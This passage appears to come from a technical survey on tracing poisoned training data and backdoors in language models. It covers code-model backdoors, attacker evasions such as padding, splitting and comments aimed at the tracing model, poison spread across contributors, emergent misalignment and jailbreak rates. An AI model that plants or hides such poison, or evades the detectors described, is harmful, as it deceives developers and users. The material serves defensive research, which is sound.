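Language models are harder to trace this way because only one line of a long output may be harmful. CodeTracer, which Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, uses no gradients and relies on the bad completion resembling the training data that caused it.

The researchers fine-tuned a code completion model on 80,000 clean Python files plus 20 planted ones. For an attack called TrojanPuzzle, they planted 140 files because it makes seven variants of each. They tested eight attacks, each with three kinds of unsafe code. One kind fills in a web page template without neutralising dangerous input, another switches off the check that a website is genuine, and the third opens a server to every network the machine is on. Some attacks disguise the code, for example by importing a library under a false name or assembling the library's name from character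 codes. Before any tracing, the attacks succeeded on 17% to 89% of the targeted prompts.

CodeTracer works in three steps. A separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the reported prompt and completion and writes a "fingerprint". This is a structured description of the vulnerability, with a standard form of the unsafe code, the ways in which it could be disguised, and the offending lines themselves. Next, the system looks for files that contain similar code. It splits every training file into functions and uses a pre-trained encoder to turn each function into a vector, in which similar code gives similar numbers. A file's score is that of its best-matching function,

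$$H(c,d)=\max_i\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f(c),f(d_i)\big),$$

where $c$ is the offending code, $d_i$ are the functions in file $d$, $f$ is the encoder and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The maximum matters because an average over the whole file would let a thousand harmless lines drown out three bad ones. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files. In the last step, the language model compares each of these with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

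CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files in all 24 combinations. When the researchers ran Shan and colleagues' method on the same task, it missed between 17% and 89%. Without the fingerprint, CodeTracer missed between 31% and 51%, and with clustering in place of the language model's judgement, it missed between 40% and 85%. Tracing one completion took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

Gao and colleagues attribute the older method's failure to the planted files, which attackers write to look like ordinary code, so they form no separate cluster. Scarcity alone cannot explain the failure, because 20 files in 80,000 is 0.025%, more than the 0.01% at which the older method traced Bullseye Polytope. A likelier reason is that most of a planted file is normal code, which dominates a gradient computed from the whole file, whereas a planted picture pushes the model towards one wrong label. If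 the poison never separates from the clean data, the method has no clean cluster to test and discard.

CodeTracer also withstood attackers who knew how it worked. Padding the malicious function with irrelevant code raised the share of planted examples it missed to 5%. Adding comments that told the language model to ignore the surrounding lines left that share at 2%. Splitting the unsafe code across several functions, each harmless alone, did not help the attacker either.

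The method depends on resemblance, though, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect on the model. An unsafe template that a programmer wrote in good faith years ago would match the fingerprint whether or not it contributed to the backdoor. The cause may also not look like the symptom, as with the car-maintenance advice that led a model to suggest robbing a bank. In that case, a search using a fingerprint of the bad answer would find the wrong data or nothing.

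### Tracing to a participant

In federated learning, the investigator cannot see the training examples at all, only the weight changes that participants sent. The method that Jia and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 therefore looks for malicious participants. For the reported input $x$ and its wrong label $y$, it gives participant $i$ the score

$$s_i=-\sum_{t\in\Omega}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot g_t^{(i)},$$

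where $\Omega$ is the set of saved checkpoints, $w_t$ the model at checkpoint $t$, $g_t^{(i)}$ the change that the participant sent, and $\alpha_t$ the step size. Each term estimates how far the wrong answer's loss would have fallen if the server had applied that participant's change alone. A high score means that the participant pushed the model towards the mistake.

Honest participants with many examples of class $y$ also score highly, so the method computes a second score, $s_i'$, in the same way for an unrelated input (a random one is enough) with the label $y$. These honest participants score highly on both inputs, while malicious ones score highly only on the reported one. The method groups participants by their two scores, excludes groups whose average $s_i$ is not positive, and flags the remaining groups as malicious if their ratio of $s'$ to $s$ is no higher than the ratio for all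 the remaining groups combined.

Suppose 20 malicious participants each have $s=4$ and $s'=1$, and 10 honest ones each have $s=3$ and $s'=6$. The overall ratio of $s'$ to $s$ is $80/110\approx0.73$. The method flags the malicious group because its ratio is 0.25, and does not flag the honest group because its ratio is 2.

With this threshold, the method will identify at least one participant as a culprit whenever any group has a positive average score, even if the reported failure was an ordinary mistake and every participant is honest. This happens because the overall ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group must lie at or below it. The investigator therefore has to establish that poisoning occurred before running the method. Jia and colleagues treat this as a separate step and adapt their method to help with it.

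An attacker can also spread poison over several participants. *UTrace* proves that this defeats any test that removes one participant at a time, in the idealised case where a single model fits both the clean data and the poisoned data as well as possible. That model is then optimal for every mixture of the two. If the retailer's 200 planted transcripts had come in equal parts from two contractors, removing either contractor's share would change the proportions but leave the backdoor in place, and the test would miss both. Shan and colleagues' clustering avoids this problem when it works, because it groups examples by their effect on the model, regardless of who supplied them.

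UTrace, the paper's system, avoids the trap differently. It compares the gradient of each training example with the gradient of the failure at several checkpoints, then scores each data owner by the average similarity of their closest examples, typically the top 32. Extra copies held by someone else do not change this score. In tests with ten owners, the threshold for an accusation was set so that only 0.1% of innocent owners should exceed it. UTrace then identified at least 95% of malicious owners in the BadNets attacks, even with four of them working together. Against Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack, this strict threshold let it identify only half of the malicious owners in tests with one, about 1% in tests with three, and none in tests with four.

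### How rare poison undermines an accusation

Percentages that look excellent in a table can be nearly useless when planted examples are very rare. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents among 10 million, and a tracing method has 97% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which means that it wrongly flags one innocent document in a thousand. It finds about 242 planted documents and misses about 8. It also flags about 10,000 innocent ones. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and planted share $\pi$,

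$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}=\frac{0.97\times0.000025}{0.97\times0.000025+0.001\times0.999975}\approx2.4\%.$$

About 41 of every 42 flagged documents are not planted. If 10% of the data were poisoned, the same method would have a precision of 99.1%. To reach 99% precision with only 250 planted documents, it could wrongly flag at most two or three documents out of 10 million.

Planted data made up 10% of the training set in the BadNets and eyeglasses experiments, so their high precision is weak evidence that a method can find rare poison. The Bullseye Polytope result on ImageNet is much stronger evidence, because the attacker had planted only about 128 of the 1.3 million pictures (0.01%). Precision was 99.3%, or about one false flag per search. Some methods can therefore be precise enough to find rare poison, at least on pictures whose gradients separate well.

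CodeTracer's results show this problem with real files. Gao and colleagues report its false positive rate as 0.00, but they also report that it flagged 25 to 72 innocent files per experiment. With only 20 planted files to find, between 22% and 44% of the flagged files were planted. Overall accuracy hides this. In one experiment CodeTracer classified 99.95% of the files correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored 99.98%. On a larger set of 8 million clean files, CodeTracer still missed at most 2% of the planted files. It judges only 500 files per report, which limits the number of false flags however large the dataset is, but 500 is still a lot compared with 20 planted files.

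Low precision matters less for deleting the listed documents than for accusing the people who wrote them. Deleting 10,000 innocent documents removes 0.1% of a 10-million-document dataset, which most developers would accept. But an honest supplier of 100,000 documents should expect about 100 flags from the method above, so the presence of flagged documents doesn't by itself implicate a supplier. An excess of flags is more informative. If all 250 planted documents came from a supplier of that size, the count would be about 340, far above what chance would produce.

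Even this comparison assumes that false flags are spread evenly across suppliers, and they rarely are. A supplier whose honest data resembles the failure will collect more of them, as the participants with many examples of the wrong label did in Jia and colleagues' experiments. A fair comparison is with other suppliers of the same kind of data, which for the retailer means other contractors whose transcripts include many legitimate refunds. If the attacker used 250 separate accounts to plant one document each, no account would stand out.

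Inspecting the flagged items by eye works better for some attacks than for others. A reader can spot the contractor's invented transcripts, but subtly altered pictures show no obvious sign of tampering. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of those with altered content and correct labels.

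Their own method compares every remaining training picture with a small set that an expert has verified as poisoned or clean, and takes a vote weighted by similarity. On CIFAR-10, against attacks without a trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 planted pictures and discarded less than 2% of the data (up to 1,000 pictures). As many as half of the discarded pictures may therefore have been clean. This is a good result for cleaning a dataset, but it means that being discarded is weak evidence that a particular picture was planted.

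Running a second method on the 10,242 flagged documents would leave about 10 innocent documents and 235 planted ones, if it had the same error rates as the first method and its mistakes were independent. But two methods that both look for text resembling the failure will tend to make the same mistakes. Records of who delivered a document and when are more useful as a second test, because their errors don't depend on the document's contents.

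### Attacks that nobody has reported

All of these methods explain only the reported failure. When several independent attacks have poisoned the same model, Shan and colleagues aim to find only the data behind the observed failure, and they would count poison from another attack as a false positive. Suppose the retailer's contractor also planted 50 transcripts in which the phrase "as Dana confirmed" makes the model reveal another customer's address. Making the model forget those transcripts would not affect the bad refund, so the loss test would rule them out as a cause.

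How much a search misses depends on how closely an unreported attack resembles the reported one. When Shan and colleagues planted two triggers that led to the same wrong label and put both into one input, their system grouped the poison for both triggers together. CodeTracer searches for unsafe behaviour whatever the trigger, so it might also find a second phrase that produces the same unsafe code. Gao and colleagues planted four attacks in one dataset, reported a failure from only one, and found that CodeTracer missed at most 2% of that attack's files. They interpret this as precise attribution to the true source, but the result doesn't show whether CodeTracer ignored the other three attacks or found them too. Those attacks account for only about 60 files at the default number of poisoned files, and wrongly flagging all 60 among 80,000 would still round to the false positive rate of 0.00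 they report.

A search based on the bad refund has nothing to match in an attack with a different purpose. The retailer's best lead on the phrase about Dana is therefore the contractor's name. Once the refund transcripts point to one contractor, the retailer can examine everything else that contractor delivered, including transcripts that passed every test based on the bad refund.

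## Scoring every training example by its influence on a behaviour

Some failures can't be traced from a single report. Suppose the retailer's model has also started making false claims in all sorts of conversations, and no particular phrase triggers them. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, so it can rank all 20,200 transcripts. The investigator only has to express the behaviour as a number, such as the log-probability of one bad reply or an average over a hundred of them.

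The most direct way to measure a transcript's influence is to remove it, retrain the model, and see how the number changes. Doing this for every transcript in this dataset would take 20,200 training runs. An influence function estimates the same change from the existing model, without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

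### Reweighting one example

The derivation, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out in full, starts by giving one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective. With $n$ training examples, the weights become

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the original model $\hat\theta$, and $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels the example's own term, which amounts to removing it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

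$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

As $\epsilon$ changes, the weights have to move so that this sum stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$ shows how they move:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

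Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If $\phi(\theta)$ is the number that measures the behaviour, the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on it:

$$\mathcal I(z)=-\,\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The negative gradient $-\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ is the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights. The change is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because a larger one would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data, and large in directions where the loss is flat. The gradient $\nabla\phi$ then converts the change in the weights into a change in the behaviour. A positive score means that giving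 $z$ more weight in the training loss would strengthen the behaviour, and removing $z$ should change $\phi$ by about $-\mathcal I(z)/n$.

Two weights are enough to show why the inverse Hessian matters. Let $\phi$ be the log-probability of the bad refund, with $\nabla\phi=(1,1)$, and let the loss curve steeply along the first weight and gently along the second:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

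| Transcript | Its gradient | Score without $H^{-1}$ | Score with $H^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 0) | 3 | 0.3 |
| B | (0, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| C | (−3, 0.5) | 2.5 | −0.7 |

Without the Hessian, A appears to contribute most to the bad refund and B least. With it, B ranks first, because A's gradient is large in a direction where the weights barely move, and C's score changes sign. An investigator who ignored the curvature would delete A and C first, and deleting C would make the bad refund more likely. A backdoor may well depend on flat directions, where the weights move easily. Honest transcripts never contain the phrase "per our usual arrangement", so they do little to constrain the weights that matter only when it appears.

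The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that it curves upwards in every direction around that minimum, and that training has reached it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that neural networks usually violate these assumptions. Developers stop training early, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, which leaves $H^{-1}$ undefined or misleading. The standard remedy, damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which first applied the method to language models with at least 810 million weights, set this constant at a tenth of each layer's average curvature. In the example above, that would add 0.525 in both directions and reduce B's score from 2 to about 0.98. The ranking would stay the same, but the score would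 no longer quite estimate the effect of removing B.

Even an exact measurement of the effect of removing one example would depend partly on the randomness of retraining, and it would miss the combined effect of a group such as the 200 planted transcripts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of deleting or reweighting the data.

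### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has about $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, so nobody can compute or invert it. The most faithful approximation in wide use is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one computed from the activations entering the layer and the other from the gradients at its output. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have 34 million in total. Fitting these matrices takes a pass over training data, and another pass corrects the curvature along each main direction.

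Plain gradient similarity skips this by treating $H$ as the identity matrix. It compares the gradient of each training example with the gradient of the behaviour, as in the third column of the table above. TracIn, a well-known version, adds up these comparisons over several checkpoints.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested how much accuracy the shortcut loses. They trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the text and once without the sentences that their filters flagged as containing a particular grammatical construction. They kept only test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the first model had evidently learned the construction from the removed sentences. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the construction. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final correction, did best on all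 four constructions, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method.

The results varied widely, however. The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", which an ordinary keyword search found every time. For facts about the world, no method exceeded 35%. Most of the other high-scoring sentences in the grammar tests were related to the tested construction but didn't contain it. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". A transcript with a high score may therefore have contributed to a behaviour that it doesn't display, so the score is a weak basis for accusing the person who wrote it.

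Subtracting each training example's score for a contrasting output can sharpen the results. For reflexives, the researchers had to score each training sentence for the correct test sentence and subtract its score for a nearly identical incorrect one. The retailer could likewise score transcripts for the bad refund and subtract their scores for a proper reply to the same customer. The influence of features both replies share, such as polite phrasing, would then largely cancel out.

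The length of an example also distorts gradient scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that an example's gradient is an average over its tokens and tends to be larger for short replies, so a transcript can score highly just because it is short. Dividing each gradient by its size removes that advantage but can favour short texts for a different reason. When Sindlinger and colleagues did this, 22% of the top sentences for factual questions were fragments without a finite verb, such as a city and a date. One mention of the right name dominates the gradient of such a short text.

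### Compressing gradients to cover a million examples

Storage is the next obstacle. One gradient of a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and each training example has its own gradient. SimpleLoRIF, which Reddy and colleagues published in October 2026, compresses these gradients. For each layer, it projects the incoming activations and the outgoing gradients onto 32 random directions each, which gives a table of 1,024 numbers. This table can replace the layer's full gradient because random projection roughly preserves the similarity between vectors. The method then approximates the table by the product of two lists of 32 numbers, so it stores only 64 numbers per layer for each example.

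SimpleLoRIF also computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks (groups of layers), so the backward calculation can stop early. This cut processing time by 92% compared with using every block. With a 600-million-weight model, SimpleLoRIF processed 939,343 examples in 61 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors.

To save more work, they left out the curvature, arguing that they needed only a ranking, not the size of each effect. But in the two-weight example, leaving out $H^{-1}$ changed the ranking too. Whether this omission matters in practice seems to depend on the task. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found EK-FAC only slightly better than gradient similarity at choosing which bad advice to remove, a smaller gap than in the grammar tests.

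Reddy and colleagues first tried SimpleLoRIF on emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code leads to harmful answers on other subjects. They collected clearly harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from two models trained this way, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral-Small-24B. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

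The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. Before the insecure-code training, it was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, so the clear separation on Mistral appeared only after that training. The Mistral result is notable because insecure code and harmful advice share so little wording. On Qwen, a secure example outranks an insecure one in about 40% of comparisons, which makes the result weak.

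The separation could also arise because a model's gradients differ between text it has trained on and text it has not. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. The control with the original models cannot rule this out, because they had trained on neither set. A stronger test would retrain once without the high-scoring insecure examples and once without the low-scoring ones, then compare the results.

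The researchers did retrain in their second experiment, which used Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe responses, and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu. They fine-tuned each of four models on SafeTulu three times and attacked them with GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

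| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by an AI judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu did best on every model and reduced general ability only slightly. The gains were smaller, between 3 and 7 percentage points, against a harder attack that approaches its goal over several turns. All the researchers work at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published the filtered dataset, so others can repeat the training.

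On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 20% of the data lowered the success rate to 30.3%, but removing 40% brought it back up to 39.0%. The larger cut may have removed more of the examples that make the model safer. The filter discarded about 40% of each of two subsets meant to teach models to handle harmful requests and jailbreaks, including plain refusals. It may have done so because the gradients partly reflect an example's subject, which a refusal shares with an unsafe response.

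### Scores from internal representations

RepT, the method of Li and colleagues, represents each example by two vectors from one layer instead of by weight gradients. One is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the reply, which describes how the model's internal state would have to change to begin that reply. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the failing case. It usually uses the layer whose activations differ most from the previous layer's, or the last layer if none stands out.

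To test RepT on a backdoor, the researchers took 5,000 ordinary instruction examples and poisoned 250 of them by putting the letters "TY" in front of the prompt and changing the sentiment of the reply. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the backdoor then worked on more than 99% of triggered prompts. For every model, at least 99.7% of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned. None of the seven gradient methods they tried got above 7.7%, and picking examples at random would have given 5%.

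Most of the gradient methods also did poorly at finding openly harmful examples in otherwise harmless data. The best of them was LESS, which also compresses gradients. Its precision was 90% to 98% among its top ten examples but below 30% among its top 250. Li and colleagues attribute the failure on the backdoor to how closely the poisoned examples resembled the clean ones.

RepT's success is less general than the figures suggest. Every failing prompt and every poisoned example began with the same two letters and had the same format, so their activations had an obvious feature in common. The researchers' other tests, on harmful requests and false facts, also used training examples that resembled the failures. In Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, a simpler method that compares only the last token's activation did badly whenever the question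 was worded differently from the training documents. RepT's gradient vector might help in such cases, but the backdoor test doesn't establish whether it does. The test does show that RepT can find a trigger's examples before anyone has identified the trigger. The retailer would need this if it knew about the bad refund but had not noticed the phrase.

Broad behaviours need a different kind of query. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on extreme opinions and asked it about revenge, its violent answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Standard influence functions traced the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Their alternative, Concept Influence, uses a probe, which here is a direction $v$ in one layer's activations along which a trait such as malice increases. It defines the behaviour to explain as $\phi=v^\top a(x,\theta)$,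 where $a$ is the activation on a test input $x$, and keeps the rest of the influence formula the same. With this query, the top-ranked themes were slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The researchers also showed that two much cheaper scores are simplified versions of this formula. Treating $H$ as the identity, and ignoring how a change in the weights alters activations on different inputs, leaves only the pull that an example exerts on the activations along $v$. The difference between two activations approximates that pull:

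$$v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],$$

where $y$ is the training reply to prompt $x$ and $y'$ is the reply the model would have given anyway. This score is called projection difference. Dropping $y'$ gives the vector filter, $v^\top a(x,y)$, which avoids generating any replies. The vector filter, however, cannot distinguish an example that would teach malice from one that repeats what the model already does.

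Kowal and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, removing the top-ranked examples and retraining each time. Concept Influence did best overall. The scores that take little compute were competitive when the bad data resembled the behaviour, as with malicious opinions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. A probe for malice gives an arithmetic mistake a low score, even if training on many such mistakes makes the model worse.

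The vector filter did best on real conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full set raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, with a malice score of 0.8. The scores that take little compute need only the original model, so developers can use them to screen data before training, as Kowal and colleagues recommend.

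A small experiment applied the same approach to a backdoor that nobody had reported. The researchers trained a 33-million-weight model to produce hostile text whenever a deployment tag appeared. They looked for internal features that the backdoor training had created, without using knowledge of the tag or the hostile text, and ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. The ranking separated backdoor examples from clean ones well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. To find the features, they needed a copy of the model from before the backdoor training and a separate set of clean data, which an investigator may not have.

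The reported costs come from different models and hardware, so they are comparable only within a study.

| Method | What it needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Gradients from the trained model, plus the curvature estimate | 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples, not counting the curvature (Kowal and colleagues) |
| Concept Influence | The same, plus a probe | 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples |
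| Projection difference | Activations, a probe and newly generated replies | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples |
| Vector filter | Activations and a probe | 57 seconds per 1,000 examples |
| RepT | Activations and their gradients at one layer | 22 minutes on a 7-billion-weight model, against 20 hours for an influence function (Li and colleagues) |
| SimpleLoRIF | Gradients from the last four blocks | About an hour for 939,343 examples on eight processors (Reddy and colleagues) |

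At Kowal and colleagues' rates, the retailer could score its 20,200 transcripts in about 19 minutes with the vector filter or six and a half hours with an influence function, and either is practical. For a million examples, the influence function would take 13 days on the same hardware.

### Why the best labeller may not choose the best removals

In September 2026, Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, showed that labelling examples as bad and deciding which to remove are different tasks. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice and asked it 44 questions ten times each. Another model graded about 45% of the answers as misaligned. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on the misaligned answers, removed a fifth of the examples, and retrained 12 times for each choice of which examples to remove.

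Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, was much less useful. Removing the examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

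The content of the advice helps to explain the increase. In one of the most influential examples, the advice to a jobseeker was to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the least influential, the advice to an engineer with 14 years' experience was to take a beginners' course. Both are bad advice, but the second is close to an ordinary weak answer. Mild examples like this probably weaken the effect of the outrageous ones, so removing them makes that effect stronger.

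When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard told them apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned, even though some of those examples were good advice.

For example, suppose a dataset has 500 good examples and 500 bad ones. Of the bad ones, 100 contribute 5 units of misalignment each and 400 contribute 1 unit each. The developer can remove 200 examples. A perfect labeller that treats all bad examples alike would remove 200 of them at random. These contribute 1.8 units each on average, so removing them would eliminate about 360 units. An influence ranking that removes all 100 of the stronger bad examples, 60 of the weaker ones and 40 good examples makes 40 labelling errors but eliminates 560 units. This assumes that contributions add up,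 which they do only roughly in practice.

Influence is the more useful guide for reducing a behaviour with a limited number of deletions. But a good classifier or a careful reader is more reliable for deciding whether the contractor's transcripts are bad, since influence scores would wrongly flag the 40 good examples in the invented case as bad.

### Why rankings differ between models and methods

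Paulo and colleagues repeated the ranking with models from the Qwen and Llama families. Every model became misaligned, but their rankings of the examples differed. For bad car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, where 1 means the same order. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the difference between models. Rankings from another model still helped to filter OLMo's data, but generally less than OLMo's own.

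Some disagreement is expected because every term in the influence formula depends on the weights. An example may correct an error that one model makes and another doesn't, and the two models' losses may be flat in different directions. Reddy and colleagues found that transfer can also work in only one direction. When their misaligned Mistral model processed Qwen's harmful answers, the AUC fell only from 0.865 to 0.832. When the misaligned Qwen model processed Mistral's answers, the AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247, so secure code outranked insecure code about three times in four.

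SafeTulu is a more encouraging case, since removing examples selected with a 600-million-weight Qwen model benefited Llama and Olmo models. Reddy and colleagues suggest that resemblance to unsafe responses is a more general signal than the indirect link between insecure code and harmful advice. The retailer can use a small stand-in model to screen data for obvious problems, but it should use the affected model itself to explain an odd behaviour.

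The ranking of training examples also depends on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately on their rankings, but those that used different kinds agreed little. They conclude that gradients, internal activations and shared wording capture different notions of influence. Agreement between RepT and an influence function is therefore better evidence that a transcript contributed to the behaviour than agreement between two gradient methods. When RepT and the influence function disagree, the scores alone don't show which is right.

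### Why a low score does not mean harmless

A low influence score means that an example makes little difference when all the others are present, but it is weak evidence of what the example would teach without them. Paulo and colleagues tested this by training on small parts of the bad career advice. The most misalignment-inducing 5%, about 295 examples, produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time. A different 5%, chosen to have the least effect, still produced them about 20% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original model. Only the lowest 1% seemed to have almost no effect, even when the researchers repeated those examples to keep the amount of training constant.

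Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the career advice therefore left most of the problem in place, and the model was still misaligned in 40% of its answers. The remaining examples had much the same effect on the model, and each had a modest score partly because the others made it redundant.

Repetition also makes the scores less accurate. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and varied how many documents taught each fact. A gradient method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. An attacker who plants 200 transcripts with the same phrase creates this sort of repetition.

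Part of the reason is that training reduces the gradient of whatever the model has already learned. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1-p$, which is only 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Once the model has learned a behaviour well, the words that teach it may therefore contribute almost nothing to the score, while hundreds of ordinary words around them add noise. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* identifies similar noise from neutral words in unsafe text.

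Yu and colleagues removed the factor $1-p$ by using a different loss, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and many misleading ones, plain gradient similarity found 100% of the correct documents with these two changes, up from 1% without them. The facts were short and artificial, so a backdoor spread over a whole conversation may be harder to recover. Until someone tests that, a low score is not a good reason for the retailer to keep one of the contractor's transcripts.

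## Checking by retraining that the traced data caused the behaviour

A high influence score is only a prediction that removing an example would weaken the behaviour. Counterfactual retraining tests that prediction by training the model again without the suspected data. If the retailer retrains without the 200 traced transcripts and the phrase "per our usual arrangement" no longer produces a refund, the retailer has direct evidence that those transcripts were the cause. Retraining can also serve as a repair.

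### Designing a fair comparison

The new run should start from the last checkpoint before the model saw the suspected data, and only the data should change. For the retailer, this means fine-tuning the original language model again, which takes little compute.

Removing examples can weaken a behaviour they did not cause, simply because the model trains on less data. The developer therefore also needs runs that leave out an equal number of randomly chosen examples. The effect of the traced data is then

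$$\Delta=\bar b_{\text{random}}-\bar b_{\text{traced}},$$

where each $\bar b$ is the rate of the behaviour averaged over several runs. Random examples may still be a poor match. All 200 planted transcripts end in a refund, so leaving them out also makes refunds rarer in the training data. A control that leaves out 200 honest refund transcripts would show how much of the change comes from that alone.

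Paulo and colleagues did 12 training runs on each version of the bad career advice, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. If the rate varies between runs with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For $s=4$ percentage points, that is 5.7 points with single runs and 1.6 points with 12. With that much variation, the researchers could not have used single runs to distinguish the five-point drop after removing the most influential fifth from chance. The results hardly changed when they repeated some of the remaining examples so that every model trained for the same number of steps.

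The test prompts should differ from the prompts used for tracing, or the developer may only learn that the removed examples affected those prompts. The retailer could use bad refunds from its logs for tracing and newly written requests for testing.

The developer must also check the retrained model's general abilities, since a model can stop misbehaving simply because its training failed. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee removed the examples that a probe linked to talk of ethical frameworks, which seemed to reduce that habit sharply. But the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant, and on every other behaviour it also scored like the model before fine-tuning.

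If the behaviour falls well below its level in the random control, the removed examples contributed to it. If it does not fall that far, they may still have contributed, because planted transcripts that the tracing missed could keep the backdoor working.

A complementary test is to train on only the suspected examples and check whether they are enough to produce the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues sorted the career advice by influence, split it into tenths and trained on one tenth at a time. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised misalignment by 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential lowered it by 20. The influence scores were therefore informative across the whole dataset, including the middle of the ranking.

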